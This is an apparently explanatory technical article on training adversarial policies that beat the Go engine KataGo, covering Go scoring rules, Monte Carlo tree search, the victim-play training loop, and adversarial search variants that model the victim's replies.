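# Training adversarial policies against Go engines that use tree search

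## Go, KataGo and how a search-based engine chooses its moves

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well against others. The best-known cases come from Go, a board game in which computer programs have outplayed the strongest humans since the late 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their agents won most of their games against KataGo but lost to amateurs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, including some trained specifically to resist such attacks. The attacks depend on a few rules of Go and on how KataGo looks ahead and learns.

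### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and its stones come off the board. Because a group is captured whole, one capture late in the game can change the score by dozens of points.

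A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured. The opponent can never fill both, because a stone played into either one has no liberties and is removed immediately. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* defines a stricter version of this idea, in which a group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a ring, usually with enemy stones inside. Like any group, it is captured when the opponent fills all its liberties, both inside and outside the ring. Its owner can normally save it by capturing the enemy stones inside first, which Tseng and colleagues describe as trivial for a human in the games they studied.

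Players could capture and recapture forever. Black captures a single stone, White captures the stone that took it, and the board returns to its earlier position. Go players call this ko. Computer Go usually prevents the endless repetition with a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. A player who wants to recapture in a ko therefore has to play elsewhere first and hope the opponent responds there.

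A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if play went on, and remove them before counting. A computer needs a scoring rule that doesn't depend on agreement. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, gives such a rule in ten short statements. Each player scores one point for every stone of their own on the board and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to their own colour. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. White also receives a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5, and the half point prevents ties.

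Under this count, a single stray stone can change who wins. Suppose Black has 50 stones on the board and has walled off 30 empty points in a corner. White also has 50 stones, and the other 231 empty points form one connected area that human players would award to White. If no black stone touches that area, White wins by 287.5 to 80. If one of Black's 50 stones stands inside it, the area touches both colours, so neither player scores it and Black wins by 80 to 56.5. White could easily have captured the stray stone, but only by playing on instead of passing.

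Wang and colleagues used KataGo's own variant of these rules, which softens the effect slightly by removing enemy stones from areas enclosed by pass-alive groups before counting. A large, loosely held area does not qualify, so the example still holds. KataGo's network receives the rules in force as part of its input, and no other rule set was more common in its training. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo treat the end of a game as people do. If KataGo passes too early under these settings, it loses under rules it trained on, which counts against the objection that it had learned to pass when a human would.

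### One network and a tree of continuations

David Wu created KataGo and described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), a paper from the trading firm Jane Street. According to Wu, the design largely follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. KataGo uses one neural network with several outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, including passing. The value head estimates who will win from the current position. Other heads speed up learning by predicting, for example, the final score and which player will own each point at the end.

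The network can play alone by taking a move straight from the policy head, but KataGo normally plays better by looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search starts at the root, which is the current position, and follows moves through positions already in the tree. At each position, it favours moves that have a good average evaluation so far, a high probability from the policy head, and few previous tries. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds that position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages of all the positions above it. The search repeats this until its budget runs out, and KataGo then generally plays the move that the search explored most.

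The search tree also contains the opponent's moves. KataGo uses its own network for both sides, in effect as if it were playing a copy of itself, and assumes that the opponent will play towards the positions this network rates as worst for KataGo.

The number of visits, or search steps per move, measures how much the engine searches. One visit means no search, and a few hundred or a few thousand is ordinary. Ten million, the most that Wang and colleagues tried, takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

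### Learning to imitate its own search

KataGo learned without any human games. It began with random play and then played against itself, with search, millions of times. For a position in one of these games the training data hold two main facts: how the search divided its steps among the possible moves, and who eventually won. The policy head learns to reproduce the first and the value head to predict the second. Put compactly, the core of the quantity that training minimises in Wu's design is

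$$L = -1.5\,\log w \;-\; \sum_{m} s(m)\,\log p(m) \;+\; 0.00003\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here w is the probability the value head gave to the actual result, so the first term shrinks as the head's forecasts improve. In the middle term, m runs over the moves, s(m) is the share of the search that went to move m after some pruning of exploratory steps, and p(m) is the policy head's probability for m. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

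If the search spent 70% of its steps on a move the policy head had given a 20% probability, training moves that probability towards 70%. Search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so imitating it improves the policy. The better policy then improves the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

Two details of the training procedure are relevant to the attacks. Each game yields only one result, however long it lasts, so the value head is always short of data. Wu partly addressed this by having KataGo use a full search (600 steps at first, later 1,000) for a random quarter of moves and a quick search (100 steps, later 200) for the rest. Only the fully searched turns supply training data, but KataGo finishes far more games. The ownership predictions also help, because after a lost game they show which part of the board the network misjudged, which the result alone does not.

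KataGo also mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter, on fully searched turns, to find moves that the policy head would overlook. Apart from such exploration and some variation in rules and board size, the network learns about the positions that arise when KataGo plays itself.

KataGo's 2019 training run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting engine was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, and took about a fiftieth of the computation to train.

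### Network names and checkpoints

The name b6c96 means that the network processes the board in a stack of 6 blocks and represents each point at each stage with 96 numbers, called channels. KataGo's training runs started with small networks and moved to larger ones. Wu's run went from b6c96 through b10c128 and b15c192 to b20c256, switching to each larger network once it had trained on the same games and caught up with the smaller one. According to Tseng and colleagues, b6c96 has about 1 million adjustable weights and the later b40c256 has about 47 million. One evaluation by the larger network takes nearly 50 times as much computation.

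Longer names also record how much training a network has had. The main victim of the first attacks, b40c256-s11840935168-d2898845681, has 40 blocks and 256 channels, and was trained for 11.8 billion steps on 2.9 billion rows of game data. Wang and colleagues call it Latest because it was the strongest network with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments in 2022. Tseng and colleagues call it base-victim.

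Latest comes from a public run named kata1, which followed three earlier runs on private or sponsored machines. According to KataGo's training site, the run began on 28 November 2020, and by spring 2024 nearly 1,100 volunteers had contributed about 60 million games. The site then held 732 networks from the run. Anyone can download these saved copies, or checkpoints, which range from near-beginner level to the strongest network at the time, so an attacker can train against opponents of increasing strength.

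The network named Latest is no longer KataGo's newest. The training run was still going in 2026, and in July of that year KataGo released its first official version to support transformer models, which have a different network design. The project describes them as stronger than all its earlier models.

### How strong the main victim is

Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest without search would be rated about 2738 on goratings.org, a site that ranks professional players. That is the level of a weak professional. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss.

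The figure comes from a chain of comparisons that starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that at 80,000 visits ELF would beat the world's best player, then rated 3845, at least nine times in ten, which implies a rating of 4245 or more. ELF's final model was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4395, and KataGo's best network of 2019 was roughly level with it, so they gave that network the same rating at 80,000 visits. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against a comparable KataGo network using only 1,600 visits, a deficit of 823 points. By extrapolation, increasing KataGo's visits from 1,600 to 80,000 adds another 834 points. Subtracting both from 4395 gives 2738.

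The anchor is the weakest part of the estimate. Twenty wins out of twenty establish a win rate of at least about 83% with 95% confidence, short of the 90% assumed, and a different anchor would shift every rating that depends on it. The Go server KGS provides a rough check. Bots running a slightly earlier KataGo network without search ranked there among players from the European top 100, though KGS ratings are imperfect because people play less carefully than in tournaments and some cheat. The bare network seems to be about as strong as a weak professional. The main text of the same paper calls it competitive with top professionals, which is hard to reconcile with a rating 1,100 points below the best of them.

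With 8 visits of search, Latest gains about 325 points and enters the world's top 500. By the 2023 estimate, it is superhuman above 128 visits and rated about 4500 at 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human. Tseng and colleagues give a lower threshold of 64 visits, but for a stronger network from December 2023. They rate that network at 3951, compared with a highest-ever human rating of 3877. Their calculation starts from the same 2738 rating, so it does not independently support the earlier figure. By their numbers, Latest would be rated about 5124 at 4,096 visits, a common setting in the attack experiments.

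All of these estimates assume that ratings are transitive, meaning that if A beats B by a certain margin and B beats C by another, A's margin over C follows from those two. They need this assumption because they compare Latest with human professionals indirectly, through ELF OpenGo and an older KataGo. The assumption is reasonable for players who are all trying to play good Go, but it fails for an agent trained against a single opponent. A rating of 4500 or 5000 is therefore a poor guide to how KataGo will fare against such an agent.

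Wang and colleagues first trained an adversarial agent called the pass-adversary. It takes a corner and leaves stray stones in the area KataGo has surrounded. If KataGo is playing without search and passes too early, the adversary wins when the score is counted. Their second agent, the cyclic-adversary, gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it, even when KataGo searches deeply.

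## Access to the victim, and training on games against it

Both adversaries were trained with the same method and under the same limits on the attacker. The limits matter because some ways of beating KataGo are trivial. An attacker who could copy its network would win about half the games without training anything, and one who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

### A game against a frozen opponent

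Wang and colleagues treat Go as a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Zero-sum means that one player gains whatever the other loses. In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions, so a Go state has to include enough of the move history to apply the superko rule.

The victim is frozen, meaning that its network does not change while the adversary trains. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out, this turns the two-player game into a single-player problem. Write s for the state, a_α for the adversary's action, a_ν for the victim's action, π_ν for the victim's policy and T for the rules that produce the next state. For the adversary, the game then develops according to

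$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The victim does not learn while the adversary trains, so its behaviour is part of the adversary's environment. One step in this environment is the adversary's move followed by the victim's reply. Finding the moves that earn the most reward is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the victim were learning too, the problem would keep changing as the adversary improved.

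Freezing the victim is realistic for software that people train once and then deploy. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. KataGo's training run continues, but each released network is fixed.

Because Go is zero-sum, the adversary can only hurt the victim by winning. In a cooperative game, an agent trained to minimise its partner's reward can succeed by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in STORM, a game in which agents earn reward by collecting coins. The standard attack drove every victim's reward to zero because the adversary learned to collect no coins, which reveals no weakness in the victim.

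### What the attacker may see and do

The attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but cannot read the weights or compute gradients through them. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program's network has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so Wang and colleagues chose to impose this restriction. Tseng and colleagues observe that without it, an attacker could reach a 50% win rate without any training by having the victim play itself.

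Gray-box access still gives the attacker a lot. The adversary queries the victim's network throughout its own search, and its training uses older checkpoints of the victim, which the maker of a closed product would probably not release. The attack also uses KataGo's training code and hand-designed input features, although Wang and colleagues say that any AlphaZero-style system would work in principle.

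During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. So it has to start from an empty board and reach positions that KataGo misjudges, while KataGo is trying to win.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, instead took positions from recorded games and added "meaningless" moves to the end of the move history, either one stone and a pass or one black stone and one white. Each stone had to lie in territory that a player already held and change the win probability by no more than 0.1, as evaluated by an "examiner", KataGo with 800 search steps. An attack on the choice of move succeeded if KataGo picked a sound move before the change and one that lowered the win probability by at least 0.5 afterwards.

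On 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the two-stone attack found such a position in every game when KataGo used up to 25 search steps, and in about 13 games when it used 50. Amateur players could identify all the sampled mistakes as losing moves when the target was a network without search, and 70% of them when the target used search.

Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic, because the altered history implies that KataGo chose a seemingly pointless move on its previous turn. They add that an attacker who can force an opponent's move has easier ways to win, such as making it play the worst move on the board.

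One of Lan and colleagues' findings gives the objection some support. KataGo's network receives the last five moves as input, and they concluded that the attack often works because the networks rely too much on the last one. When they averaged the network's policy over the original history and a reordered one, the one-stone attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58%. The two-stone attack still worked in 89% of games, so the unnatural history is unlikely to explain all of the attacks' success.

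Lan and colleagues argued that the trained adversary beat KataGo only because the scoring rule counted dead stones that nobody had captured, and that it would lose under "realistic" judgement. They were responding to an early version of the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, described only the trick of getting KataGo to pass too early. Their criticism of that trick is correct under human scoring, but it doesn't apply to the later cyclic-adversary, which captures its opponent's stones on the board.

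Lan and colleagues show that KataGo misjudges positions close to ordinary ones, but they acknowledge that they had no systematic way of steering a game into such a position. Direct search for situations an agent handles badly remains attractive because it takes little compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which requires no gradients or training and does not depend on the target's architecture. Training an adversary takes far more compute, but it produces a player that can reach the bad positions by itself.

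### What counts as success

Wang and colleagues judge an attack by its win rate and by how much computation the adversary needs in training and during play. They also record the average score difference but don't use it to measure success, since a half-point win counts as much as a larger one.

Win rate alone is too weak a test, because an attacker could train KataGo for longer than the victim or let it search more deeply, and then win most games by playing better Go. Counting the attacker's computation rules this out. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to use the word "attack" even for a much more efficient way of training a strong player. They want an adversary that beats the victim but loses to players the victim beats.

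Tseng and colleagues use the computation measure to define robustness. For a victim that spends a fixed amount of computation per move and a chosen probability p, the p-level training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation that can train an adversary to win at least a fraction 1 − p of games while spending no more computation per move than the victim. At p = 50%, this can never exceed the computation used to train the victim, because an identical player trained from scratch would win half the games. A successful attack gives an upper limit on robustness, and an attack that takes less computation to train could always lower that limit.

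The adversary normally uses 600 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of them call the victim's large network and the rest call the adversary's much smaller one, so a move takes roughly as much computation as 300 visits by the victim. Against Latest at 4,096 visits, the adversary uses less than a tenth of its opponent's computation per move. It uses far more than its opponent when Latest plays without search, so those wins don't meet the definition's condition on computation per move, however high the win rate.

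### The idea's origin in simulated robots

The method combines AlphaZero-style training with an attack that Gleave and colleagues had used on simulated robots. Their victims played four two-player games in a physics simulator: a penalty shootout, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoid bodies and one with four-legged bodies. Other researchers had trained these victims by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, against random older versions of their opponents to make them robust.

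For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does no look-ahead. At the end of each game, the adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or tie. It could sample the victim's actions without limit but had no access to the victim's weights or activations. Training ran for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

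In the runner-and-blocker game, the adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attack was less reliable in humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game. There, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell over trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normally trained opponents. The attack also did poorly against the four-legged robots.

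To check whether a victim would fail against any opponent it had never met in training, Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the runner-and-blocker game, but 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout. So in most of the games, being unfamiliar was not enough for an opponent to beat the victim.

They then tested whether the adversary was winning through what the victim observed. They "masked" the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting value. Against a normal blocker, masking made the runner worse, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, the masked runner won 99% of games, so the adversary had not been winning by physically stopping the runner.

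This is the clearest evidence in the study that the adversary had found a flaw in the victim's policy and had not simply become good at blocking. The test has no direct equivalent in Go, because a Go position consists of both players' stones, and a program that did not receive its opponent's stones as input could not play.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by training it further against its adversary, which reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

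It was unclear whether this would carry over to Go. The robot victims were not superhuman and did not search ahead, and small changes in their continuous movements could make them fall. A Go player chooses among separate moves, and KataGo can check a move by looking ahead before playing it. Wang and colleagues say a misleading board position constructed by Michael Dennis, who co-wrote both papers, inspired them to try.

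### The victim-play loop

Wang and colleagues call their training procedure victim-play. It replaces KataGo's self-play games with games against the frozen victim and otherwise keeps the cycle of searching and learning from the search.

1. The current adversary plays a game against the victim. On its own turns it searches with 600 visits, using adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), in which the victim's network supplies the victim's moves inside the tree. On the victim's turns, the victim chooses a move in its usual way.
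2. The training system stores one row of data for each of the adversary's turns. A row holds the position, how the adversary's search divided its visits among the possible moves, and how the game ended. The system stores nothing for the victim's turns.
3. The adversary's network trains on random batches of recent rows, in the same way as KataGo's network does in self-play.
4. The updated network plays the next games. The victim stays the same until the adversary wins often enough to move on to a stronger one.

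The adversary's training data leaves out the victim's turns because a policy head learns to reproduce whatever moves it trains on. This discards half of each game, even though the victim is the far better Go player. If the data included KataGo's moves, the adversary would learn to play like KataGo, and at best would become a smaller copy with the same weaknesses and no particular tendency to seek positions that expose them. Wang and colleagues describe the aim as exploiting the victim without mimicking it.

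The victim's moves still influence what the adversary learns, because they help create every position it trains on and determine whether its plans work. If the adversary leaves a group half-surrounded and the victim ignores the threat, the game result and later searches lead the adversary to rate that plan more highly, even though it would fail against a careful amateur.

Wang and colleagues report that the cyclic-adversary trained on about 1.01 million games, and Tseng and colleagues report that it trained for 545 million steps, where a step is one use of one row. At about four uses per row, that is roughly 136 million rows, or 135 adversary turns per game.

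### Settings

Most of the settings come from KataGo's own training. The table compares them with the 2019 run that Wu described.

| Setting | KataGo's 2019 run | Adversary training |
|---|---|---|
| Network | b6c96, growing to b20c256 | b6c96 throughout |
| Visits in a full search | 600, later 1,000 | 600 |
| Quick searches | On three quarters of turns | None |
| Batch size | 256 rows | 256 rows |
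| Uses of each data row | Similar, but variable | At most 4 |
| Komi | Random, usually near 7 | Not randomised |
| Handicap games | 5% of games | None |
| Branching off to try unusual moves | 2.5% of positions, and early in 5% of games | None |
| Test before a new network takes over | Must win 100 of 200 games | None |

The limit of four uses per row keeps the network from training too long on old games. Training pauses at the limit until new games arrive.

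Wang and colleagues switched off KataGo's variations in komi, handicaps and openings, because an adversary only needs to beat one opponent under one set of conditions. Those variations mainly serve people who use KataGo to study their own games, and Wu expected them to have little effect on its strength. Wang and colleagues also dropped the test for new networks, which is meant to keep training stable, because their training was stable without it. They still varied the board size, and only 35% of games used the full 19×19 board. Tseng and colleagues later raised this to 53.6%, since they judged their adversaries only on that size.

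The adversaries use b6c96, the smallest network in KataGo's runs, which reduces the compute they need. They lose to ordinary amateurs, but the size of the network is probably not the reason, since Wu rated a self-play network of the same size at strong or top amateur level with 1,600 search steps. Their training never rewarded them for playing well against anyone except KataGo.

The frozen opponent includes both the network's weights and the settings that turn its output into moves, and an adversary may come to depend on those settings. Tseng and colleagues noticed a large gap between players' strength in training and in evaluation. They traced it to a cautious rule for choosing the final move, which KataGo uses in matches but not in training. They turned the rule on during training and changed other victim settings to match those used in evaluation. Some of their runs had already started,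 so those adversaries trained against slightly different opponents before and after the change.

### Starting from random weights

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary random initial weights because their access rules forbade copying the victim's and because they wanted the adversary to explore. A network that already plays good Go is likely to improve by playing better Go, whereas one with random weights has no established way of playing and may find a plan that no sensible player would try.

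A random network loses nearly every game against a competent one. If every game ends in defeat, the value head can reach a low error by predicting defeat in every position. The search then has almost no basis for preferring one move over another, so the policy head has nothing useful to imitate.

KataGo's additional training targets, the final score and the owner of each point, let the adversary learn even when it loses every game. These targets already speed up ordinary self-play, and they help the adversary more. If it loses the whole board in one game and keeps a corner in the next, both games count as losses, but the score and ownership targets differ, so the network can begin to learn what keeps stones alive.

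The search can make some use of this difference, because KataGo gives a small weight to the score as well as to winning. In Tseng and colleagues' runs, a loss in which the opponent took the entire board was worth about −1.35 to the adversary, compared with −1 for the loss alone. When every move seems to lose, the search therefore tends to select the one with the smallest defeat. Starting against weak victims also helps, because the adversary wins some games earlier in training.

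### Starting from an early KataGo network

Starting from a network that can already play would avoid this slow beginning. Wang and colleagues tried it with cp63, an early KataGo checkpoint of the same b6c96 size as the adversary. The victim was Latest with a patch that stops it from passing too early by allowing a pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is completely safe for it.

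The adversary learned to exploit a weakness in the patch by setting up a seki, a local stand-off in which whoever moves first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, which at the end of the game means passing. The patched KataGo could not pass while legal moves remained in the seki, so it had to play one and lose its stones.

In Wang and colleagues' example, Latest plays Black with 128 visits. Without the patch it passes and wins by 8.5 points, but with the patch it plays into the seki, and White captures the stones and wins by 25.5. The adversary consistently built similar positions and beat the patched victim, but it lost to the original Latest.

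The attack technically succeeded, since the adversary had learned to beat the patched program it trained against, but it revealed nothing about KataGo's network. Victim-play finds a weakness in whatever opponent it faces, including any code around the network, so researchers have to check separately that the weakness is the one they care about. The cyclic-adversary passed this check because it beat the original Latest as well as the patched version, which it had trained against starting from random weights.

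Seki may have been easier to reach for a network that could already keep groups alive than for a randomly initialized one. A single run can't establish that, or that starting from a KataGo checkpoint usually leads to a worse exploit.

### Starting from an earlier adversary

A trained adversary can serve as the starting point for training another. Tseng and colleagues built nearly all their later adversaries this way, usually starting from the finished cyclic-adversary or a descendant of it. To get a different kind of attack, they sometimes started from a much earlier checkpoint of the same run. That checkpoint was saved when the adversary first beat Latest playing without search, before it had learned to capture rings.

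Such a warm start needs the old training data as well as the old weights, because of how KataGo chooses what to train on. It draws rows from a sliding window of the most recent data. If N is the total number of rows so far and m₀ is the initial window of 250,000 rows, the window size m is

$$m = \frac{0.4\, m_0^{0.35}}{0.65}\left(N^{0.65} - m_0^{0.65}\right) + m_0$$

When N equals m₀, the bracket is zero and the window contains all the data. After that, the window grows more slowly than the total, so its share of the data shrinks. At 1 million rows it holds about 475,000, nearly half, and at 100 million rows about 7.7 million, less than 8%. Early in training, there are few games, and they go out of date quickly because the network is changing fast. Later, the network changes slowly and benefits from a larger and more varied sample.

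A trained adversary with an empty data store would restart with the smallest window, 250,000 rows. At 135 rows per game, that is fewer than 2,000 games, and Tseng and colleagues warn that the network would overfit to them. Setting a larger window directly would have required generating millions of new rows before training could begin.

They solved this by pre-seeding the run with the earlier network's training history, which raises N in the formula and fills the window with existing games. The cyclic-adversary has an estimated 136 million rows of training history, so a run that starts from it begins with a window of about 9 million rows.

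At first, nearly all of those rows come from games against the previous victim, so the adversary keeps practising its old exploit while data on the new victim builds up. New games fill the window after about 10 million rows, or 40 million training steps. Tseng and colleagues saw the effect when they alternated between training an adversary and retraining its victim. Each adversary run was long enough to push all the previous round's games out of the window. The victims trained for fewer steps with a window that began at 68 million rows, so they kept their games from every earlier round.

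## Searching with a model of the victim

When the adversary looks ahead, about half the moves in its search tree are the victim's, and the value of a plan depends on them. An ordinary search chooses these moves with the searcher's own network, which is the wrong network to use when the adversary's plans depend on the victim's mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead tried several ways of choosing them with the victim's network. These methods differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need.

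### The opponent inside an ordinary search

Each step of KataGo's search, also called a playout, walks down the tree from the current position. A rule known as PUCT picks each move of the walk. When the searcher is to move, the walk follows the move c with the highest score, which Wu defines as

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

V(c) is the average evaluation, from the searching player's perspective, of all the positions the search has examined after c. P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, and N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c. The sum counts the playouts through all the moves available at that point. Everything after V(c) is a bonus for likely moves that the search has explored little.

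Suppose 100 playouts have passed through a position, and treat V as a win probability. Move A has an average of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.5 and 80 playouts. Move B has an average of 0.50, a policy probability of 0.2 and 4 playouts. A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.94, so the next playout tries B. If B's average stays at 0.50, its bonus falls from 0.44 to 0.11 by the time it has 20 playouts, and A leads again.

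An untried move has no average yet, so KataGo gives it the average of the position above it, minus 0.2 times the square root of the total policy probability of the moves already tried there. If that average is 0.50 and the tried moves account for 64% of the probability, an untried move starts at 0.34. This makes the search less likely to try new moves once it has tried the most probable ones. At the root, KataGo drops this reduction when it adds exploratory noise.

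On the opponent's turns, the walk follows the move with the lowest value of

$$V(c) - 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

V still estimates how well the searcher will do, and both V and P still come from the searcher's network. As playouts accumulate, most of them go to the reply that is worst for the searcher according to that network, and the average value of the searcher's original move approaches the value of the position after that reply.

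After the last playout, the engine picks a move with probability proportional to N(c)^(1/τ). At a low temperature τ, it nearly always plays the move with the most playouts.

This model of the opponent is accurate in self-play because the opponent has the same network. It fails in victim-play because the adversary's network has not learned to move like KataGo, and because a trap only works if the opponent misses something that the adversary finds.

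Suppose an adversary must choose between a safe move, which wins 30% of the time, and a trap, which wins 95% of the time if the victim ignores it and 5% if the victim answers it. An ordinary search finds the victim's correct reply, devotes most of its playouts to it, and estimates that the trap wins about 5% of the time. The adversary therefore plays the safe move, no matter how often the real victim would ignore the trap.

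The pass-adversary's trick has the same structure. The victim's most damaging reply is to play on and capture the stray stones. An ordinary search would evaluate the trick against that reply and give it almost no value.

Joshi (2025, *Search-contempt*) measured a similar effect in queen-odds chess, where the stronger player starts without a queen and needs the opponent to make mistakes. Joshi varied the amount of search used by a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, against a fixed opponent.

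| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary PUCT | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary PUCT, the engine did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. A deeper search finds better replies for the imagined opponent as well as better moves for the engine, so the engine stops choosing moves that rely on mistakes its real opponent would make.

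Joshi's alternative, search-contempt, uses PUCT on the engine's own turns. At each position where the opponent is to move, it uses PUCT for a set number of playouts, then freezes the proportions in which the replies have been tried and samples all later replies in those proportions. Further search therefore improves the engine's play without improving the imagined opponent's. But the imagined opponent is still a weakened copy of the engine, and makes the mistakes the engine would make with little search. An attacker who can run the victim's network can use the victim's actual mistakes instead.

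### Sampling the victim's replies

In the simplest variant of A-MCTS, called A-MCTS-S (the S is for "sample"), the walk draws the victim's move at random from the victim's policy head. If x is a position where the victim is to move and π_ν is the victim's policy, then

$$c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x)$$

The search splits playouts among the victim's replies roughly in proportion to the victim's own probabilities, even when one reply is far worse for the adversary than another. If the victim's policy head gives 90% probability to replies that ignore the trap, about 90 of every 100 playouts through the trap follow those replies. The search then values the trap at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 and ranks it above the safe move. With these numbers, the trap is the better choice whenever the victim ignores it more than about 28% of the time.

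On the adversary's own turns, the walk still uses PUCT, but with weighted counts. Each position x in the tree has the weight

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the adversary is to move at } x, \text{ or the game is over} \\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move at } x \text{ and the game is not over} \end{cases}$$

Let N_w(y) be the total weight of a position y and everything below it in the tree, and let V_w(y) be the weighted average evaluation of the same positions. At a position x where the adversary is to move, the walk follows the move c that maximises

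$$V_w(c) + \alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_w(x) - 1}}{1 + N_w(c)}$$

The constant α has the same role as 1.1 in KataGo's formula, and subtracting 1 leaves x itself out of the count. P(c) here comes from the adversary's policy head. After the search, the adversary chooses its move with probability proportional to N_w(c)^(1/τ).

Wang and colleagues do not explain the zero weight, but it suits the way the adversary is trained. Its value head trains only on positions from the adversary's own turns, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be guesses. Finished games keep their full weight because the rules determine the result. Victim positions still use up visits. If about half of the adversary's 600 visits call the victim's network, as Tseng and colleagues estimated, only about 300 evaluations per move go into the averages.

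The choice of victim model affects training as well as play. If an inaccurate model makes the search overrate a trap, the adversary's policy head, which is trained to imitate the search, learns to propose that trap more often. The results of real games counteract this error because they depend on the victim's actual moves.

A-MCTS-S almost exactly models a victim that plays without search. When the victim does search, it usually plays better than its policy head, so A-MCTS-S underestimates it. Suppose the victim's search makes it answer the trap 80% of the time. The trap is then worth 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, which is less than the safe move's 0.30. A-MCTS-S still values the trap at 0.86, so the adversary plays it. If the victim answered only half the time, the trap would be worth 0.50, and playing it would be correct even though the estimate is too high.

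Longer plans magnify such errors. Suppose a plan works only if the victim overlooks a danger on five consecutive turns. If the policy head overlooks it 90% of the time on each turn, A-MCTS-S estimates the plan's chance of success at 59%. If the victim's search reduces the rate to 50% per turn, the real chance is 3%.

Underestimating an opponent also makes a player's own moves worse. Joshi tested search-contempt in ordinary chess by having engines that used it play against themselves with 1,000 playouts per move. Most games were draws when the limit on PUCT at the opponent's positions was very high. Lowering the limit to about 5 reduced draws to roughly half of the games, because both sides were playing moves that are good only against weak opponents.

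Even for a victim without search, A-MCTS-S leaves out one detail. A Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board, but a neural network may give slightly different probabilities for the different versions. KataGo reduces this inconsistency by averaging the policy over several versions, both at the root of a search and when it plays without searching:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{root}} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} \circ \hat{\pi} \circ g$$

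Here G is a random selection from the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Each g in G transforms the board, π̂ gives probabilities for the transformed board, and g⁻¹ maps those probabilities back to the original orientation. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ includes this averaging in its model of the victim, so simulating each victim move can take up to eight times as much computation.

### Running the victim's search inside the tree

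A-MCTS-R, the recursive variant, starts a new search for the victim at each victim position in the adversary's tree. This search uses the victim's network and ordinary MCTS, so it reproduces the victim's errors, including the assumption that the adversary plays like KataGo. If it also uses the real victim's visit count and settings, the model is exact, although randomness in the search can still produce a different move. In the trap example, A-MCTS-R would find that the victim answers 80% of the time, value the trap at about 0.23 and choose the safe move.

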